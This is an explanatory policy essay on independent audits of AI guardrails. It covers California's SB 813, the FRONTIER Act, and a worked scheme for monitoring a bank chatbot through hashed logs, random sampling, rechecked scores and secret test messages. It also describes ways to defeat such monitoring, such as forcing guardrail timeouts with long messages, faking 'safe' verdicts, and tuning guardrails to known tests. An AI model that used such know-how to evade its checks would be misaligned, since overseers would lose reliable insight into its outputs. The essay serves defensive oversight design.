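Most proposals for outside checks cover companies that train the most advanced models, so they would not apply to a bank that deploys a chatbot. But they address questions that would come up in any audit of deployers, such as who may do the audit and who pays for it.

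Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The paper recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even the best current audits can't rule out that a company has misled its auditor.

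The paper also finds that outside assessments rarely look at platform-level controls, and that most are one-off snapshots. It recommends automatic monitoring between audits, findings that lapse when the system changes, and a body that audits the auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits. (The paper notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.)

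Business groups object that there is hardly anyone to do this work. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). CPA Practice Advisor's column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) makes the same complaint about Illinois. The shortage is real, but few people will train for audits that no one has to buy. Any audit requirement should address quality from the start, because plants in Gujarat bought reports for less than an honest audit cost.

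*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes a narrower proposal. It separates compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own framework, from reviews of whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Illinois has since made them compulsory for the largest developers, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Compliance is also the easier thing to check first for guardrails, because it leaves less to the auditor's judgement.

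California has a voluntary system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private auditors that the state recognises as qualified to assess AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 813, in September 2026, along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay the IVO that assesses it, but the fee can't depend on the result. An IVO could still favour the company in the hope of being hired again.

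Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped this presumption, and an audit is now only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change was wise, because legal protection makes a lenient certificate more valuable and so increases demand for lenient auditors. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

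Fathom, which promotes IVOs, sponsored the California bill, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported it. TechNet opposed a June version, arguing that companies would face conflicting standards because Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that the proposed seven-member commission could understand every industry that uses AI. The final law gives the commission's job to an existing state agency, which must consult working groups.

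The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require very large developers to hire a licensed IVO to judge every six months whether their safety practices were adequate. Smaller frontier developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development costs over three years, would need only a compliance audit. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who favours the bill, expects IVOs to compete on quality because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But auditors in Gujarat's old audit market also competed for clients, and many sold false passes cheaply. The government could revoke a bad IVO's licence, but it would first have to recheck the IVO's work.

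Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and more than 200 state legislators objected that it would override state laws. The current bill would still override new state rules on frontier audits, but it would generally leave states free to regulate how companies deploy AI, so a state could probably still require audits of guardrails.

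A September 2026 accord between the White House and large AI companies also calls for outside assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified to do the assessments. Desai's company would benefit from stricter entry rules because it sells AI audits and was the first company AIUC accredited, but the objection is consistent with what happened in Gujarat.

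Two linked California bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, came closest to covering ordinary deployers. As of July 2026, they would have required companion chatbot operators to have an independent audit every year, under professional standards set by the attorney general.

### A scheme for 10 million requests a month

Suppose a bank's chatbot handles 10 million requests a month that need an output check, and the regulator requires a valid check on 99 per cent of them. That leaves room for short outages but also allows 100,000 unchecked answers a month. An attacker who learned to make the check time out, perhaps by sending very long messages, could get unchecked answers while the bank still met the requirement. The bank must therefore also go back and check every answer that was missed, and report what it finds.

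For each request, the bank's gateway records the guardrail's version, its score, whether it blocked the answer, and hashes of the question and answer. The gateway adds a random number to each text before hashing it, so that nobody can identify a short message by guessing it. It links the records in a chain and sends the chain's latest value to the regulator every hour. The regulator receives about 720 short numbers a month, which reveal nothing about customers. If the bank later changes a record, the chain will no longer match the values the regulator holds. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

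The developer's bill shows 10 million calls, but the bank's log has only 9,970,000 records. The bank must keep a record of each call, even when one request needs several. After the month ends, the regulator draws 3,000 random numbers between 1 and 10 million. About nine will be higher than 9,970,000 and have no matching record, and each counts as a failure. The bank then supplies the records for the rest, with their texts.

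An auditor assigned by the regulator reruns the guardrail on each text and compares the exact scores, such as 0.0137, with those the bank reported. Exact scores are hard to guess without running the check, but verdicts are easy to fake. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a bank that never ran the check could write "safe" beside every answer and be right about 2,997 out of 3,000 times. Differences in hardware can shift a score slightly, so the auditor has to allow a small margin.

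The comparison still leaves a gap of up to an hour, because the bank could send an answer first and calculate the score just before the next hourly report. A signed statement from protected hardware could close this gap if the customer's software required one with each answer. The regulator could also send messages that the guardrail should block and see whether the chatbot answers them.

Suppose the sample contains nine missing records, eight timeouts and four scores that don't match. That makes 21 failures, or 0.7 per cent of the sample, and the true rate probably lies between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent. The regulator has announced that a bank fails the test at 40 failures or more, so this bank passes.

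| True share of failures | Chance that the bank fails the monthly test |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 1% | About 5% |
| 1.5% | About 79% |
| 2% | More than 99% |

A bank exactly at the limit would fail a test by chance about once every two years. A failed test should therefore lead first to a larger sample, and to a fine only if that sample confirms the problem.

Better detection also lets a regulator offer a smaller fine reduction for confessing. When the chance of detection was 4 per cent, the regulator had to waive 96 per cent of the fine to make confession worthwhile. Here, a 25 per cent reduction is enough for a bank that knows it is skipping at least 1.5 per cent of its checks. The bank would have to report the lapse within, say, 21 days of finding it and before the regulator draws that month's sample. It would still repay what it saved by skipping the checks.

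Finally, the regulator publishes the estimated coverage, the number of missing records and the guardrail's version, but none of the texts.

In the table below, "field evidence" means that researchers or regulators observed a similar rule in another industry, so the evidence applies to guardrails only by analogy.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 99% coverage | Judgement, with no evidence for this particular number |
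| Missing records count as failures | Field evidence: nearly perfect compliance in the US Acid Rain Program, which also had continuous instruments and a market for allowances |
| Tamper-evident log | Prototypes for AI agents, with no field evidence |
| Sample drawn afterwards | Field evidence that air was cleaner on published monitoring dates; the remedy is an inference |
| Assigned auditor repeats the check | Field experiment in Gujarat, which tested several changes together |
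| Limited penalty relief | Mixed field evidence: US companies disclosed mostly paperwork violations |
| Published results | Field evidence from workplace safety, but only where unions were strong |

### The case for leaving small deployers alone

This scheme would be a waste for many deployers. If a bakery's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, a customer complains and the bakery fixes it. If the bakery rents its chatbot from a large cloud company, a default guardrail is probably already on. Liability covers the rare serious case without anyone reading logs. Self-checks are also better than nothing. In Norway, importers that had only filled in a form about themselves had fewer violations the next year.

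Sampling burdens small companies most, because the sample needed for a given precision hardly shrinks as traffic falls. A deployer with 10,000 requests a month would have to hand over about 2,300 of them to give the regulator the same precision it gets from the bank's 3,000. That is 23 per cent of the small deployer's requests, compared with 0.03 per cent of the bank's. Desai also warns that there will be gaps across the market if smaller developers can't afford assurance.

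This argument is strong where harm is small and customers notice it, but it fails where victims can't trace the harm or the company can't pay for it. A two-person start-up whose chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers is small by any financial measure, and a lawsuit would come too late to prevent the harm. Tiers for deployers should therefore depend on how much harm the system could do to people. King points out a related flaw in the FRONTIER Act, which counts a developer as very large only if it has both high revenue and high spending. A company could spend well over $10 billion and still avoid the top tier because it had nothing to sell yet.

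| Tier | Example | Duty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A shop's chatbot that answers questions about products | Keep a standard guardrail on and declare the tier | 0.5% of deployers a year, at random, plus serious complaints |
| Middle | A bank's chatbot that can see account details | Tamper-evident log and a published coverage figure | 5% a year, at random, plus suspected cases |
| High | An agent that moves money, or a chatbot for people in crisis | The full scheme, with every high-stakes action checked | Every month |

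By these criteria, the bank in the worked scheme would be in the high tier if its chatbot could also make payments.

Suppose a regulator oversees 9,000 low-tier, 900 middle-tier and 100 high-tier deployers. It would make 45 random checks a year in each of the two lower tiers and 1,200 in the high tier, for a total of 1,290. Monthly checks on all 10,000 deployers would total 120,000 a year.

Deployers would have an incentive to declare too low a tier. Random checks would catch some false declarations, but only 0.5 per cent of low-tier deployers would be checked each year, so the fine would have to be large to deter them.

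### Privacy, cost and checks that don't work

A monthly sample of 3,000 conversations comes to 36,000 a year, and customers never agreed to let an auditor read them. The auditor could run a copy of the guardrail at the bank, or inside protected hardware that reveals only the scores. In the example, a person would need to read only the four texts whose scores didn't match. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, such as letting a few members of the audit team see sensitive material on the company's premises.

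The bank has to keep every conversation until the regulator draws the sample, which is a larger privacy problem because thieves could steal them all. If the regulator drew a sample every week, the bank could delete most conversations after about a week. The regulator could combine four weekly samples of 750 to get the same monthly estimate.

The cost of an audit depends on what the auditor has to find out. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, cites the roughly $400,000 in model credits that METR used to investigate OpenAI's agents. That was about $300 per transcript, a price at which 3,000 samples a month would cost more than $900,000. But METR was trying to understand why agents behaved as they did over very long transcripts. Rerunning a small classifier on a short answer takes a fraction of a second, so the bank would mostly pay for engineers to build the log and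 for the auditor's time.

The most serious objection is that a guardrail can run on every request and still catch very little. A coverage rule could make this worse, because a crude keyword filter is fast and hardly ever times out, so a bank worried about its coverage might choose one over a slower model that catches more. Coverage is very easy to see, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up checking what is most visible instead of what matters most for risk.

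The regulator therefore has to test quality as well. If it sends 300 harmful messages from ordinary-looking accounts and the guardrail blocks 240, the catch rate for messages of that kind is 80 per cent, give or take about 5 points. The regulator should send harmless messages too, because a guardrail that blocks everything would score 100 per cent on the harmful ones. It also has to keep the messages secret and replace them often, or deployers will tune their guardrails to pass the test.

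Choosing the messages takes judgement, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how difficult it is to design AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want. A regulator could start without a pass mark, giving the same hidden messages to every high-tier deployer in an industry and publishing the scores. A bank's customers could then at least see whether its guardrail caught far fewer of them than its competitors' did.
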